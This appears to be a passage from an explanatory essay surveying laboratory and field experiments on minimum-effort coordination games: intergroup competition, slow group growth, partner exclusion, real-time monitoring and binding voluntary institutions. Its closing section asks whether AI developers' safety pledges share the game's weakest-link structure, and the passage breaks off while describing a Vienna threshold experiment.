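The competition removes the safety of choosing 1. When only the winners get paid, a group whose minimum is 1 can at best tie, which gives a player who chose 1 35 instead of the usual 70. A player in a group that has just lost also risks nothing by choosing a higher number if the other group keeps its minimum. The group minimum rose in the next round 51% of the time after a loss and 23% of the time after a win.

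Bornstein and colleagues then tried a milder contest, in which both groups got their normal payoffs and each member of the winning group received an extra 100. This restored the guarantee of 70. Average effort over the ten rounds was 4.5, compared with 5.3 in the harsher contest and 3.5 in groups that saw each other's results but didn't compete. With only five pairs of groups, the evidence that the milder contest raised effort at all is weak.

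Higher effort didn't necessarily make the players better off. If both groups reach 7 in the harsher contest, they tie and each player gets 65, less than the 70 each gets in the ordinary game when everyone chooses 1.

The milder contest has a similar problem. Players earned an average of 1,176 pesetas over ten rounds, excluding the show-up fee. The extra payments always averaged 50 per player per round, so they made up 500 of that total. The payoff table therefore brought in about 68 a round, again less than 70. Competition led people to choose higher numbers, but too many of those numbers were above their group's minimum.

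### Evidence from firms

An airline can't send off a plane until several crews have finished separate tasks, so departures closely resemble a minimum-effort game. Knez and Simester studied firm-wide incentives at Continental Airlines, and Brandts and colleagues cite their work as evidence that stronger incentives to coordinate are also powerful outside the laboratory. The effect is in the same direction as in the experiments on bonuses. But Knez and Simester also studied how employees monitor each other. Colleagues who can see who is holding up a plane can deal with the problem in a way that anonymous players who learn only the group minimum can't.

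Field evidence on help comes from a garment factory that Hamilton and co-authors studied. *Stand by Me* reports that teams there with the same average ability produced more when their members' abilities differed more. If output depended only on the slowest worker, these teams should have produced less, because their slowest worker would usually be slower. Hamilton and co-authors suspect that the better workers taught the others. This fits the idea that strong members can raise a group's minimum, but the teams' output may also have depended on more than their slowest workers.

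Neither case isolates the effect of a leader. A firm that brings in a new manager often changes pay and team sizes around the same time, and the manager may get the credit for the combined result, as the leaders of small groups did in the experiment by Weber and colleagues.

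## Does it help to start small or to exclude low contributors?

Both can help. Weber started with pairs and slowly added people until the groups reached twelve, and three of his nine best-informed groups were still choosing 7 at that size. Players who could refuse to deal with low contributors did better still, even in groups of 24. But excluding someone protects the remaining members only if that person's effort stops counting towards the remaining members' payoffs.

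### Growing a group from a pair

According to Weber, large firms can coordinate well because few of them start out large. Two or three founders can easily settle into high effort, and people who join later can see what the others expect of them.

To test this, he brought together twelve students at a time and gave them his lower-paying version of the 1990 game. Only two played for the first five or six rounds. The others then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule everyone had received at the start. All twelve played in the last four or five of the 22 rounds. Waiting students earned a fixed amount per round, and he kept the figure in an envelope until the end so that it couldn't influence their choices.

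In nine groups, the waiting students sat in the same room and saw every group minimum on the board. In three others, they waited in another room and joined without knowing what had happened. He compared both kinds of group with the five described earlier, which began with twelve players and all fell to a minimum of 1.

Before anyone else joined, eleven of the twelve pairs reached a minimum of 7 for at least two rounds in a row, and the other pair reached 6. The table shows the average group minimum as each group grew.

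| Entrants | 2 players | 4 to 6 players | 7 to 11 players | First round with 12 | All rounds with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Informed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Informed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Informed | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Informed | 6.6 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Informed | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Informed | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
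| Informed | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Informed | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Uninformed | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Uninformed | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Uninformed | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Five of the nine informed groups held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds at the full size of twelve players, and three of those five held 7. A sixth reached full size with a minimum of 4 but soon fell to 1. The other three were already at 1 in their first round at that size. Even the four groups that fell to 1 stayed above it until they had at least nine members, a size at which every group in the earlier experiments he collected was at 1.

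All three uninformed groups had a minimum of 1 by the time they had eight members. In each group, at least six of the ten entrants chose a number below 7 in their first round, so the low minimum wasn't due to a single pessimist. Differences between universities don't explain the contrast with the informed groups either, since all three uninformed groups played at Carnegie Mellon, as did two of the informed groups that reached full size with a minimum of 7.

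### What a newcomer needs to know

Suppose eleven people have been choosing 7 together and a twelfth joins. If the eleven now trust each other completely, each has only the newcomer to worry about, and choosing 7 beats choosing 1 as long as the newcomer is more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of twelve strangers, each player has eleven people to worry about, and each of those has to be about 94% likely to choose 7 for 7 to be the better choice.

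Slow growth therefore splits one very hard problem into ten easier ones, but it works only if each newcomer is fairly predictable. Newcomers who have watched the minimum stay at 7 can expect it to stay there again, and the existing players know that the newcomers have watched. Uninformed newcomers know no more than people playing a first round, and most first-round players in the large 1990 groups chose less than 7. When uninformed newcomers join, everyone else also has a reason to choose a lower number. Weber builds this into the learning model described earlier by assuming that uninformed newcomers increase every player's uncertainty, whereas uncertainty keeps shrinking if all the newcomers are informed.

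Informed entrants are still a risk. When nobody already in the group ever lowers their effort, the group stays at 7 only if all ten entrants choose 7 when they join. If each entrant did so with a probability of 90%, we would expect about three of nine groups to succeed, which matches the result. Across the twelve growing groups, 24 of the 34 falls in the minimum came in a round when somebody joined.

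People can also draw the wrong lesson from a known history. In one informed group, the players came to expect the minimum to drop by 1 whenever somebody joined. Several began lowering their numbers in advance, and the group's minimum ended at 1.

### How strong is the evidence for growth?

In the informed groups, 30% of players chose 7 in their fourth round at full size, compared with 5% in the groups that began with twelve. The difference is highly significant if each choice counts as a separate observation, but Weber acknowledges that this exaggerates the evidence. When he counted each group once, the one-sided p-value was about 0.1 for the comparison with groups that began large and 0.07 for the comparison with uninformed groups. He calls this test extremely conservative, but it is the right one for groups like these, and he had only a few of them.

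The three groups that held 7 are more persuasive than the p-values, because he knew of no earlier experiment in which a group of that size had done so. It is less clear how long they would have kept it up. They played only four or five rounds at full size, whereas the groups that began with twelve had twelve rounds in which to collapse, and one of those took more than four rounds to do so. In four of the five successful groups, the minimum dropped in one of the last two rounds. He attributes this to players behaving differently when an experiment is about to end, which is common in these games, but it would take a longer experiment to rule out that the drops were the start of a decline.

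In a follow-up, students acting as managers decided when to add people to their groups. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first, and the minimum fell. Two of them started over, grew more slowly, and ended with groups of twelve at minimums of 6 and 7. The other two never recovered. Weber suggests that waiting until a group is ready may work better than following a fixed schedule, though the need to wait evidently wasn't obvious to the managers.

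The managers who recovered did so by starting over. An industry or a large firm usually can't do that, and Weber says his results don't show what a group should do if it is already large and stuck at low effort.

### Recruits from groups that failed

The entrants in these experiments had either watched a group do well or seen nothing. Real organisations also take in people from places where coordination has failed, and those people may bring low expectations.

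Salmon and Weber (2017) studied this problem in *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups*. They created one group that coordinated well and one that coordinated badly, then let people move from the bad group into the good one. In some versions, anyone could move at any time. In others, only one person could enter per round, or entrants had to pass an exam. Both restrictions kept the good group coordinated, but for different reasons. This fits the growth experiment, where groups could handle one newcomer at a time if the existing members had reason to trust that person. An exam could give them that reason even if it taught the entrants nothing, because they would know that every entrant had passed.

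Groups can also grow without anyone managing the process. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* describes an experiment in which players could leave their group, groups could merge, and larger groups offered higher payoffs. In most communities, large groups formed and coordinated efficiently. They grew from small seed groups whose members chose the highest effort and didn't overreact when the minimum occasionally fell. People who had held back at first eventually joined in.

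### Choosing whom to deal with

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let players choose their partners in every round. Students in Maastricht played 30 rounds with the 1990 payoffs, in groups of 8 or 24. In some groups, everyone had to interact with everyone else. In the others, each player chose an effort and, at the same time, marked the people they were willing to interact with. Two players interacted only if each had marked the other. Each player then earned

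**(share of the others you interact with) × (20 × lowest effort among you and them − 10 × own effort + 60)**

If everybody interacts with everybody, this is the ordinary minimum-effort game. If you leave someone out, you lose a share of your payoff, but that person's effort no longer affects you.

Suppose you are in a group of eight, and six of the others choose 7 while the seventh chooses 1. If you choose 7 and keep all seven partners, you earn 10. If you choose 7 and exclude the person who chose 1, you earn six-sevenths of 130, or about 111. If you choose 1 yourself, you earn 70. Choosing 7 and excluding everyone who chose less earns you more than choosing 1 as long as at least four of the seven others choose 7.

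When players can choose their partners, a player whom everybody leaves out earns nothing, so choosing an effort of 1 no longer guarantees a payoff of 70. Partner choice therefore makes low effort riskier, and it also reduces the risk of high effort.

Riedl and colleagues note that a standard theory predicted no benefit. In that theory, players usually give the best reply to what the others did last, with occasional errors, and in the long run everybody interacts with everybody at an effort of 1. This is what happened instead:

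| | 8 players, fixed | 8 players, choosing partners | 24 players, fixed | 24 players, choosing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average effort | 4.0 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Average group minimum | 2.9 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Average group earnings per round | 630 | 913 | 1,493 | 2,444 |

Earnings were about 45% higher with partner choice in the groups of 8 and 64% higher in the groups of 24. Riedl and colleagues summarise the gain as 40 to 60%. The minimum effort reached 7 within ten rounds in nine of the ten groups of 8 with partner choice.

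The fixed groups of eight did better than groups of that size usually do. Three of the eight groups reached 7 for a while, and four sank towards 1. The contrast is starker with 24 players, where all three fixed groups had a minimum of 1 in every round. With only three groups on each side, the p-value can't be lower than 0.10, but hardly anything in the earlier research would lead us to expect 24 people to reach 7 at all.

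In both versions, players could look up what every member of their group had chosen in every earlier round. Being able to identify the low contributors was therefore not enough to raise effort in the fixed groups. Players also needed a way to respond other than lowering their own effort.

### Shutting people out and letting them back in

In the groups of eight, players almost never dropped a partner whose effort had matched or exceeded their own. The drop rate was 38% for the lowest contributor among their partners and 24% for other partners who had contributed less than they had. Low contributors who lost a partner usually raised their effort (72% or 81% of the time, depending on whether they had been the lowest), and nearly all of them kept offering to interact with the person who had dropped them.

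The players then let them back in. In the groups of 24, the share of possible pairs that interacted fell to 59% in the third round but was at least 97% from the eleventh round on. By then, players were excluding almost no one, so someone who watched only the later rounds would have seen a large group choosing 7 and no sign of how it got there.

In one group of 24, one person kept returning to low efforts, and some of the others eventually excluded that person for good. By refusing to interact with that person, they could keep choosing an effort of 7 and lose only one twenty-third of their payoff.

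In just over half of the cases where players excluded at least one partner, they earned less at first than if they had kept everyone. Exclusion could still be a good investment if players expected the low contributor to improve, and that expectation was usually correct.

In the last round, after which nobody could be excluded, a few players in most groups lowered their effort. This suggests that the threat of exclusion had kept some players at an effort of 7 long after the last exclusion.

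### Depending on only some of the others

When players drop a partner, they also depend on fewer people. Experimenters in Sydney studied the effect of depending on fewer people separately in 2017 by fixing in advance who depended on whom. A player's payoff depended on their own effort and the lowest effort among the players they depended on. Dependence could be one-way, as on a production line, where a careless worker harms those further down the line but not those further up.

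In one version, six players formed a line, and each depended only on the player just before them. In another, each depended on all the players before them. Player 1 depended on nobody in either version, so their best choice was 7. Player 2 could work this out and choose 7 too, and so on down the line, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 7.

The experimenters then added a single link, which made player 1 depend on player 6. This closed the line into a circle, so every effort level became an equilibrium, as in the ordinary game. The table shows average effort in the last of ten rounds, with ten groups in each version.

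| Each player depends on | Line | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the player before them | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| All the players before them | 6.7 | 2.1 |

The extra link did far more damage when players depended on many others. If player 1 lowers their effort because they doubt player 6, everyone who depends on player 1 has a reason to lower theirs, and the doubt eventually comes back to player 1. More links give it more routes back, while in a line it can't come back. In two groups of twelve where each player depended on everyone before them, every player also chose 7 in the last round.

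The number of people in a circle seemed to matter much less. When each player depended on just one other, average effort ended between 4.1 and 4.9 in circles of two, three, four and six players, and the differences weren't significant. There were ten groups of each size and their results varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results suggest that large groups fail in the ordinary game because each member depends on so many others, rather than because of the headcount.

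Player 1 in the lines had a private reason to choose 7, which nobody has in the ordinary minimum-effort game, so the lines' success doesn't mean that people had learned to solve that game. A circle in which everyone depends on one neighbour is a closer comparison, and effort in the circle ended only a little above the middle of the scale. The payoffs partly explain this, since each step of effort cost two-thirds of what a one-step rise in the minimum earned, compared with half in the 1990 game.

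### When the excluded person still sets the minimum

People often exclude a low contributor from the rewards of a joint effort but can't undo the harm that person has done to it. Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Excludability* with teams of four students in Valencia. Each student had 50 cents per round and decided how much to put into a joint project. They kept the rest and also received twice the lowest contribution in the team. In some teams, whoever contributed least got nothing from the project that round, unless everyone contributed the same amount. But that lowest contribution still determined how much the project paid the others.

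Suppose three members contribute 50 cents each and the fourth contributes 10. The project pays each member 20 cents, so without exclusion the three earn 20 each and the fourth earns 60. Exclusion cuts the fourth member's earnings to 40, but the other three still earn only 20 each. Each of them could have guaranteed 50 by contributing nothing.

Croson and colleagues also tried a version in which the excluded person's share went to the remaining members. The table shows averages over two ten-round games.

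| | Average contribution, share of 50 cents | Lowest contribution, share of 50 cents | Earnings, share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion (6 teams) | 22% | 13% | 52% |
| Exclusion (6 teams) | 44% | 26% | 52% |
| Exclusion, share goes to the others (12 teams) | 77% | 61% | 72% |

Exclusion alone didn't raise earnings. Contributions were higher, but with so few teams the difference could easily be chance.

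The excluded students reacted much as those in Maastricht did. After the first round, they raised their average contribution from 13 cents to 38. Meanwhile, the students who had not been excluded had lost money on their high contributions and cut their average from 37 cents to 27, so the lowest contribution in the team stayed low.

Exclusion worked much better when the project paid according to the average contribution. In that case, it raised contributions from 31% to 88%, because one low contribution couldn't cancel the benefit of the other three.

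Because the excluded person's share went to the others, members had a strong reason to outbid each other, at least once everybody was contributing something. If all four members contribute 20 cents, each earns 70. If one of them contributes 21 instead, the other three tie for lowest, and that member collects all four shares and earns 189. The higher contributions in these teams show that a prize for beating your teammates can raise effort, as rivalry between groups did in Barcelona, but not that exclusion by itself protects the people who contribute most.

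Exclusion can protect high contributors only if the excluded person no longer affects their payoff. The rules in Maastricht guaranteed this, since a dropped partner's effort no longer counted toward the minimum of the players who dropped them. Some real situations come close to this. Co-authors can stop working with a slow colleague, and a network administrator can disconnect an insecure computer.

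Other cases are less clear. Riedl and colleagues give the example of governments that restrict travel from countries with weak disease control. They concede that a virus might still arrive through a third country, but think this is unlikely if the careful countries deal only with each other.

On Hirshleifer's island, the condition fails completely. The citizens could refuse to trade with a neighbour who builds a low dike, and this might eventually persuade the neighbour to build a higher one. Until then, the sea would still come over the low dike and flood everyone, including those who refused to trade.

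## Do binding steps, monitoring and voluntary agreements help?

Binding steps and voluntary agreements raise effort even in groups that can't exclude anyone. Watching each other also helps, but mainly when everyone can see everyone else. Some groups of six and eight still fell short of the highest effort.

On Hirshleifer's island, a citizen considering a high dike needs some assurance that the others will build one too and won't change their minds halfway.

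### Holding people to their word a little at a time

Talking before the game has mixed results, partly because a player who announces 7 can still pick 1. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) tested a form of pre-game talk in which players gradually commit to what they announce.

The theory behind this comes from Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), who studied games with a preparation phase. Each player gets chances to prepare an action at random moments before a fixed deadline, and payoffs depend only on the actions in place at the deadline. A number posted early commits the player to little, because the player will probably get another chance to change it, while a number posted just before the deadline is probably final.

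A simpler version shows why this favours the efficient equilibrium. Suppose the players make their final choices one at a time in a fixed order, and each sees the numbers already chosen. The last player knows everyone else's number and earns most by matching the lowest. The second-to-last player can work this out, so they don't need to worry that the last player will go lower. The same reasoning applies back to the first player, who can expect everyone to match a 7 and so picks 7.

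When chances to revise come at random moments, players don't know which will be their last, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose two players with the 1990 payoffs have both posted 1, and each gets a chance to revise every five seconds on average. If one switches to 7 with ten seconds left, there is an 86% chance that the partner can still respond. A partner who sees the 7 earns most by matching it, so the player who switches earns about 114 on average, compared with 70 if both stay at 1. Switching has the higher expected payoff until about three and a half seconds before the deadline.

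In a group of six, all five other members need another chance. The probability that they all get one is only 48% with ten seconds left, but 99% with thirty seconds left. In theory, then, a larger group needs to start earlier, whereas in the ordinary game its members need to trust each other much more.

The theory depends on the players wanting the same thing. Calcagno and colleagues show that in a two-player game where one outcome is best for both, adding a preparation phase makes it the only equilibrium outcome. If each player prefers a different equilibrium, the prediction depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise. A preparation phase doesn't give players a common goal if they have none. *Zero-sum revision games* (Gensbittel, Lovo and colleagues, 2017) analyses the procedure for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

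Avoyan and Ramos also find that, in theory, gradual commitment leaves only the efficient outcome in the minimum-effort game. In their experiment, it significantly raised players' payoffs and led to more efficient results than several forms of non-binding talk.

The theory also suggests that players in such a procedure need to revise at different moments, because if they all revised at once, each would again have to guess what the others were about to pick. The last revision also has to be final. Otherwise, a 7 on the screen is weak evidence of what the player will actually choose.

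Some of the benefit may come from watching others and revising, without any commitment. *The effect of continuous-time cheap talk in the experimental minimum effort game* reports higher effort when players could keep changing their non-binding messages and watch everybody else's than when each player sent only one. But Avoyan and Ramos found that commitment did better than various kinds of non-binding talk, so it seems to have some benefit of its own.

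An even simpler step, letting players wait before choosing, also made efficient outcomes significantly more common in an experiment with only two effort levels. Players could either take the safe option immediately or wait and choose later. Someone who planned to play safe could have done so at once, so a player who waited was probably hoping to choose high effort.

### When everyone can see everyone

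In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2011) let players watch each other choose. They had 180 students at Chapman University play ten 60-second rounds in fixed groups of six. Everyone started at an effort of 1 and could change it as often as they liked, but only their final choice in each round counted.

In some groups, players saw the current choices of all five others. In others, each player had a place in an imaginary circle and saw only the choices of the two players next to them. In the remaining groups, players saw no one else's choice until the minute was over. After each round, all players learned everyone's final choice.

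The table shows results for ten groups of each kind. Wasted effort is the total number of steps the six players chose above their group's minimum. A player whose group always chose 7 would have earned $16.50.

| Choices visible during the round | Groups that reached the highest effort | Average minimum, last five rounds | Wasted effort per round | Earnings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 3.3 | 8.1 | $8.59 |
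| Two neighbours | 4 of 10 | 4.0 | 4.8 | $10.00 |
| All five others | 8 of 10 | 5.7 | 2.8 | $12.37 |

One group whose members could see everyone's choices shows how watching helps. Within 11 seconds of the start, five members had moved to 7. The sixth stayed at 1, and by the twentieth second many of the others were moving back down. The same thing happened in the next two rounds. In the fourth round, the sixth player moved up to 7 after ten seconds, and the group stayed there for the rest of the game.

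This group wasted no effort in ten rounds. In the ordinary game, five players who choose 7 while the sixth chooses 1 lose money every time, and they soon stop trying. Here they could try 7 without losing money, because they had time to lower their choices before the minute ended.

The average minimum over all ten rounds was significantly higher with a full view than with none. This is stronger evidence than the number of groups that reached the highest effort, which Deck and Nikiforakis describe as almost all. That number was eight out of ten, compared with five out of ten, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 18% of the time.

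The groups that saw nothing during the minute did unusually well for groups of six. None of the ten groups of that size in Weber's table was at 7 in the fifth round. The lower cost of effort probably helped, since picking 7 was worth the risk for anyone at least 40% sure that all the others would pick it too, compared with 50% under the 1990 payoffs. Seeing every choice after the round may also have helped, though Deck and Nikiforakis list two earlier experiments in which it reduced coordination failure and two in which it didn't.

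### The last few seconds

The two full-view groups that failed each had one member who kept lowering their effort just before time ran out. Nothing prevented this, because the numbers on the screen were not binding until the minute ended. In the last second, nobody had time to react to a change, so the players were back in the ordinary game.

Other players also worried about the end of the round. In the first five rounds, average effort fell during the last ten seconds in all 20 groups whose players could see at least some of the other members. In the last five rounds, it still fell in eight of the ten groups where players saw only their neighbours, but in just two of the ten where they saw everyone. Players who could see everyone seem to have learned that the others would keep their effort steady.

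A rule that lets players raise their numbers but not lower them would remove this danger. Robert Dorsey tested such a rule in 1992, in a different kind of game where contributions to a public good add up. According to Deck and Nikiforakis, watching contributions in real time generally increased them, but the increase was significant only when people couldn't take their contributions back and the good required a minimum total. Requiring a minimum makes the game more like a coordination problem, because each person's contribution is useful only if enough others contribute.

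### Seeing only two neighbours

Deck and Nikiforakis had expected a partial view to help, because information can travel from player to player in a circle. If your neighbour is choosing 7, you might infer that the person on their other side is choosing 7 too.

But your neighbour might also be choosing 7 to encourage somebody further away who is still at 1, and you can't tell whether that is the reason. Deck and Nikiforakis call this information uncertainty, and they think it explains why groups with a partial view did no better at reaching high effort than groups with no view.

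In one of these groups, every player was making a high effort late in the fourth round. With three seconds left, one of them cut their effort. The neighbours on both sides saw this and cut theirs too, and then their neighbours reacted. By the end of the round, four players had gone from 7 to 1 and a fifth was lowering theirs. The sixth, who sat furthest from the first player to drop, hadn't had time to respond. Much the same thing happened in the fifth and ninth rounds.

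A rough calculation shows that a partial view achieves little even without such panics. With these payoffs, picking 7 is worthwhile if the chance that all five others pick 7 is above 40%. If you know nothing about them, each has to be at least 83% likely to do so. If you are certain that your two neighbours will pick 7, each of the remaining three still has to be 74% likely to. A full view would remove all the doubt only if players couldn't change their numbers at the last moment.

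The partial view saved players money by cutting wasted effort by about two-fifths, because they could see when a neighbour was holding back and lower their own number in time. But it didn't stop the group from failing.

These circles limited only what players could see. Each player still depended on all five others, unlike in the Sydney circles where each depended on a single neighbour.

Economists in Australia also ran a game where players could change their effort at any time during a 60-second round. Some players saw everyone's choices, while others saw only the group minimum. Seeing everyone's choices raised average effort in this game, but not in a version where players chose once per round. The group minimum was also much higher when players saw everyone's choices, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Every version had some groups at 7 and others stuck at 1.

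Being able to move at any time did not by itself significantly change players' effort compared with games with one choice per round. Players who saw only the minimum rarely managed to raise their efforts together. When several players are at the minimum, the first to move up changes nothing that the others can see.

### An agreement that anyone may refuse

Caparrós and colleagues asked what the citizens of Anarchia could do without a government. They wanted a solution that needed no outside money or punishment and excluded nobody, and they proposed an institution that players could set up among themselves.

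They tested it at the University of Innsbruck with 272 people in 34 groups of eight, whose members stayed together for 20 rounds. Half of the groups played the ordinary game throughout. The other 17 played it for ten rounds and then had the option of forming an institution in each of the last ten, which worked as follows:

1. Each player says whether they want to join.
2. Everyone learns how many want to join, and those players then have to confirm. If even one of them refuses, there is no institution in that round.
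3. Each member privately proposes a number. The lowest proposal automatically becomes the effort of every member. Outsiders choose their own numbers at the same time.

The payoffs still depend on the lowest effort among all eight players, including any outsiders.

When all eight players join, the institution removes the risk of proposing a high effort. Suppose seven members propose 7 and the eighth proposes 3. With the 1990 payoffs, each member pays for an effort of 3 and earns 90. In the ordinary game, the seven who picked 7 would each have paid for an effort of 7 and earned 50. Members never pay for more effort than the group uses, so proposing 7 can't earn a member less than proposing a lower number.

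Members of a full institution still face strategic uncertainty because they don't know what the others will propose, but a wrong guess no longer costs them money.

The error account predicts an effort of 1 in an ordinary group of eight, but 7 in a full institution as long as errors are small. This is because each step that everyone in a full institution takes together raises the potential by 10.

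### What the groups did with it

Some groups played with the 1990 payoffs and others with the harsher ones, under which anyone whose effort is above the group minimum earns nothing. The table covers the last ten rounds. An attempt means at least two players asked to join.

| | 1990 payoffs | Harsher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the option | 9 | 8 |
| Attempts to form an institution | 90 | 78 |
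| Attempts that all joiners confirmed | 80 | 48 |
| Confirmed institutions with all eight players | 41 | 45 |
| Average minimum in full institutions | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Average minimum in all groups with the option | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Average minimum in groups without the option | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With the 1990 payoffs, groups that had the option to form an institution ended up about three steps higher than groups that didn't. Their effort showed no significant downward trend in the last ten rounds, while effort in the other groups kept falling. But their effort wasn't significantly higher in round 20 than in round 10, before they had the option. A test with nine groups could miss a sizeable rise, but the clearer finding is that the institution stopped the decline.

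With the harsher payoffs, the overall difference wasn't statistically significant, partly because one group without the option chose 7 in all 20 rounds. Given the average of 1.7 in the table, the other eight groups without the option must have had a minimum of 1 in each of the last ten rounds. If we leave out the successful group, the institution's effect on the minimum becomes significant. Dropping a group because of how it played is risky, though, and this one shows that eight strangers can occasionally succeed without help even when the payoffs are harsh.

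Under the harsher payoffs, groups with the option did finish with significantly higher effort than in round 10. The option may have helped groups recover from low effort in this version, whereas most remedies in earlier experiments worked better before a collapse than after one.

### When somebody stays outside

An institution with seven members is much riskier than one with eight. If the seven members settle on 7 and the outsider picks 1, each member earns 10 under the 1990 payoffs, or nothing under the harsher payoffs. The members can't lower their numbers in response, because the outsider chooses at the same time as they do.

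Even so, a partial institution reduces the number of people whose choices could cost a member money. Under the 1990 payoffs, proposing 7 pays a member at least as much on average as proposing 1 if a single outsider is at least 50% likely to pick 7. With two outsiders, each must be at least 71% likely to pick 7. In the ordinary game, each of the seven others must be at least 91% likely to do so.

Players seem to have understood this difference. Under the 1990 payoffs, they confirmed 39 of the 46 attempts that fell short of full membership, but only 3 of 32 under the harsher payoffs. In both versions, they confirmed nearly every attempt that included all eight players.

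In rounds without a full institution, groups with the harsher payoffs had an average minimum of about 1, so they gained almost nothing from the option. Groups with the 1990 payoffs had an average minimum of about 3.4.

Groups may have learned from the harsher payoffs to insist on full membership. Full institutions became more common over time in these groups, and after round 13 no smaller ones lasted. From round 15 on, the full institutions averaged a minimum of 6. Under the 1990 payoffs, full institutions became rarer. Partial ones worked tolerably well, so players may have felt less need to include everyone.

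Players had nothing to gain by staying outside the institution. Outsiders can't free-ride on the members' high effort, because they benefit from it only if they match it, and they have to guess how high it is. If everyone joins, members get the same benefit without guessing.

### Why full institutions didn't reach 7

The average minimum of only 5.6 in full institutions is harder to explain, since nobody could lose by proposing 7. In the 1990 experiment, nearly everyone ended up choosing 7 once extra effort was free. Those players had also just seen their groups fail, so discouragement alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps the rules of the institution were harder to follow than a new payoff table.

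Small errors would also have a large effect. If each of eight members has a 96% chance of proposing 7, all eight do so only 72% of the time. The players saw only the lowest proposal, so they couldn't tell whether one cautious person or half the group was holding them back.

Caparrós and colleagues conclude that only a model in which players make fairly frequent errors can explain their results. Theories with very small errors predict that all eight players will join and choose 7, which didn't happen. A model with larger errors correctly predicts an improvement that stops short of 7, but underestimates its size. For the last five rounds with the 1990 payoffs, it predicted an average effort of 2.5 and a minimum of about 1, but the actual figures were 4.8 and 4.4. It also predicted that players would join only about half the time, but they joined much more often.

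### Free to join, bound afterwards

Caparrós and colleagues call their institution weak because nobody has to join and it has no power to punish. Any player who wants to join can block it by refusing to confirm. A member who wants low effort can propose 1, which sets every member's effort to 1. Nobody has to put in more effort than they proposed.

But once members have made their proposals, they have no further choice. They can't see the lowest proposal and then decide whether to follow it, and they can't propose 7 and then deliver 4. In this respect, the institution is much stronger than an exchange of promises, even though players enter both voluntarily.

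A player who trusts the others to choose 7 gives up very little by accepting a binding rule, because the freedom to choose a lower number is worth nothing to them. Joining is valuable because the other seven players give up the same freedom. A player who would willingly keep a promise can therefore still benefit a great deal from a rule that forces everyone to keep theirs.

The Innsbruck experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from this rule. Players also learned how many others wanted to join, which alone may have encouraged them, and the experiment didn't test a version in which members could ignore the institution's decision. Avoyan and Ramos did compare commitment with non-binding talk, and their results make it more likely that the binding part matters.

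In the laboratory, a computer carried out the lowest proposal, so nobody had to check or enforce it. The citizens of Anarchia could sign the same agreement, but they would still have to build the dikes themselves, and each would need a way to make sure the neighbours had built theirs to the agreed height.

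## Do AI safety pledges have the structure of this game?

AI safety pledges have the structure of this game if one careless developer could cause a harm that affects every developer. But the structure is different if a developer can gain a large enough advantage by being less careful than its rivals, because in that case even developers that trust each other completely won't keep their effort high.

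Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them have made safety pledges, which are public, voluntary commitments about safeguards, testing or the conditions for pausing. A developer might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities and hold it back until safeguards are ready. Effort here means the money a developer spends and the delay it accepts for safety. Each developer controls only its own effort, just as each citizen of Anarchia builds only one stretch of the dike.

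### Does the least careful developer set the risk?

The weakest-link reading is most convincing for deliberate misuse. Suppose five companies have models that could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. If four of the models refuse and the fifth doesn't, anyone who wants help will use the fifth, and the safeguards on the other four will achieve very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) similarly argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, others could still release dangerous capabilities. The careful companies also couldn't shield themselves from a resulting pandemic.

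Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a similar assumption into a model of two competing firms. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firm that holds back less therefore determines the risk for both.

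Other harms add up across developers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that people use to make intimate images of others without consent. Each additional careless developer adds victims, so one developer's care reduces the harm whatever the others do. The victims are also outsiders, so developers may not even have the interest in avoiding harm that all players in a minimum-effort game share.

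Accidents only partly fit the minimum-effort game. Suppose five developers each have an independent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, 1% for four of them and 10% for a careless fifth. The total risk is about 13.5%. If the careless developer halves its risk, the total falls to 8.7%, but if one of the careful developers does so, it falls only to 13.1%. The careless developer matters most, but extra care by the others still reduces the total risk, whereas in a minimum-effort game it would be wasted.

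Trust matters more when one developer's care is worth less if others are careless. In the accident example, a careful developer that halves its own risk lowers the total risk by 0.48 percentage points if all the others are careful, and by 0.44 if one of them is careless, so doubts about the others give it little reason to cut back. In the 1990 game, the benefit of a step of effort drops from 20 cents to nothing if even one other player chooses a lower effort. The weakest-link reading therefore fits misuse, where attackers can choose the easiest model to exploit, better than it fits independent accidents.

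### Pledges when nobody knows where the danger lies

An experiment in Vienna compared the two kinds of harm directly, with 580 students playing in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens, and contributions to a common pool gave everyone a small return. Every member also lost €15 if the group failed to reach a danger line. In some groups, each member had to reach the line individually. In others, only the total counted, so members who gave more could make up for those who gave less.

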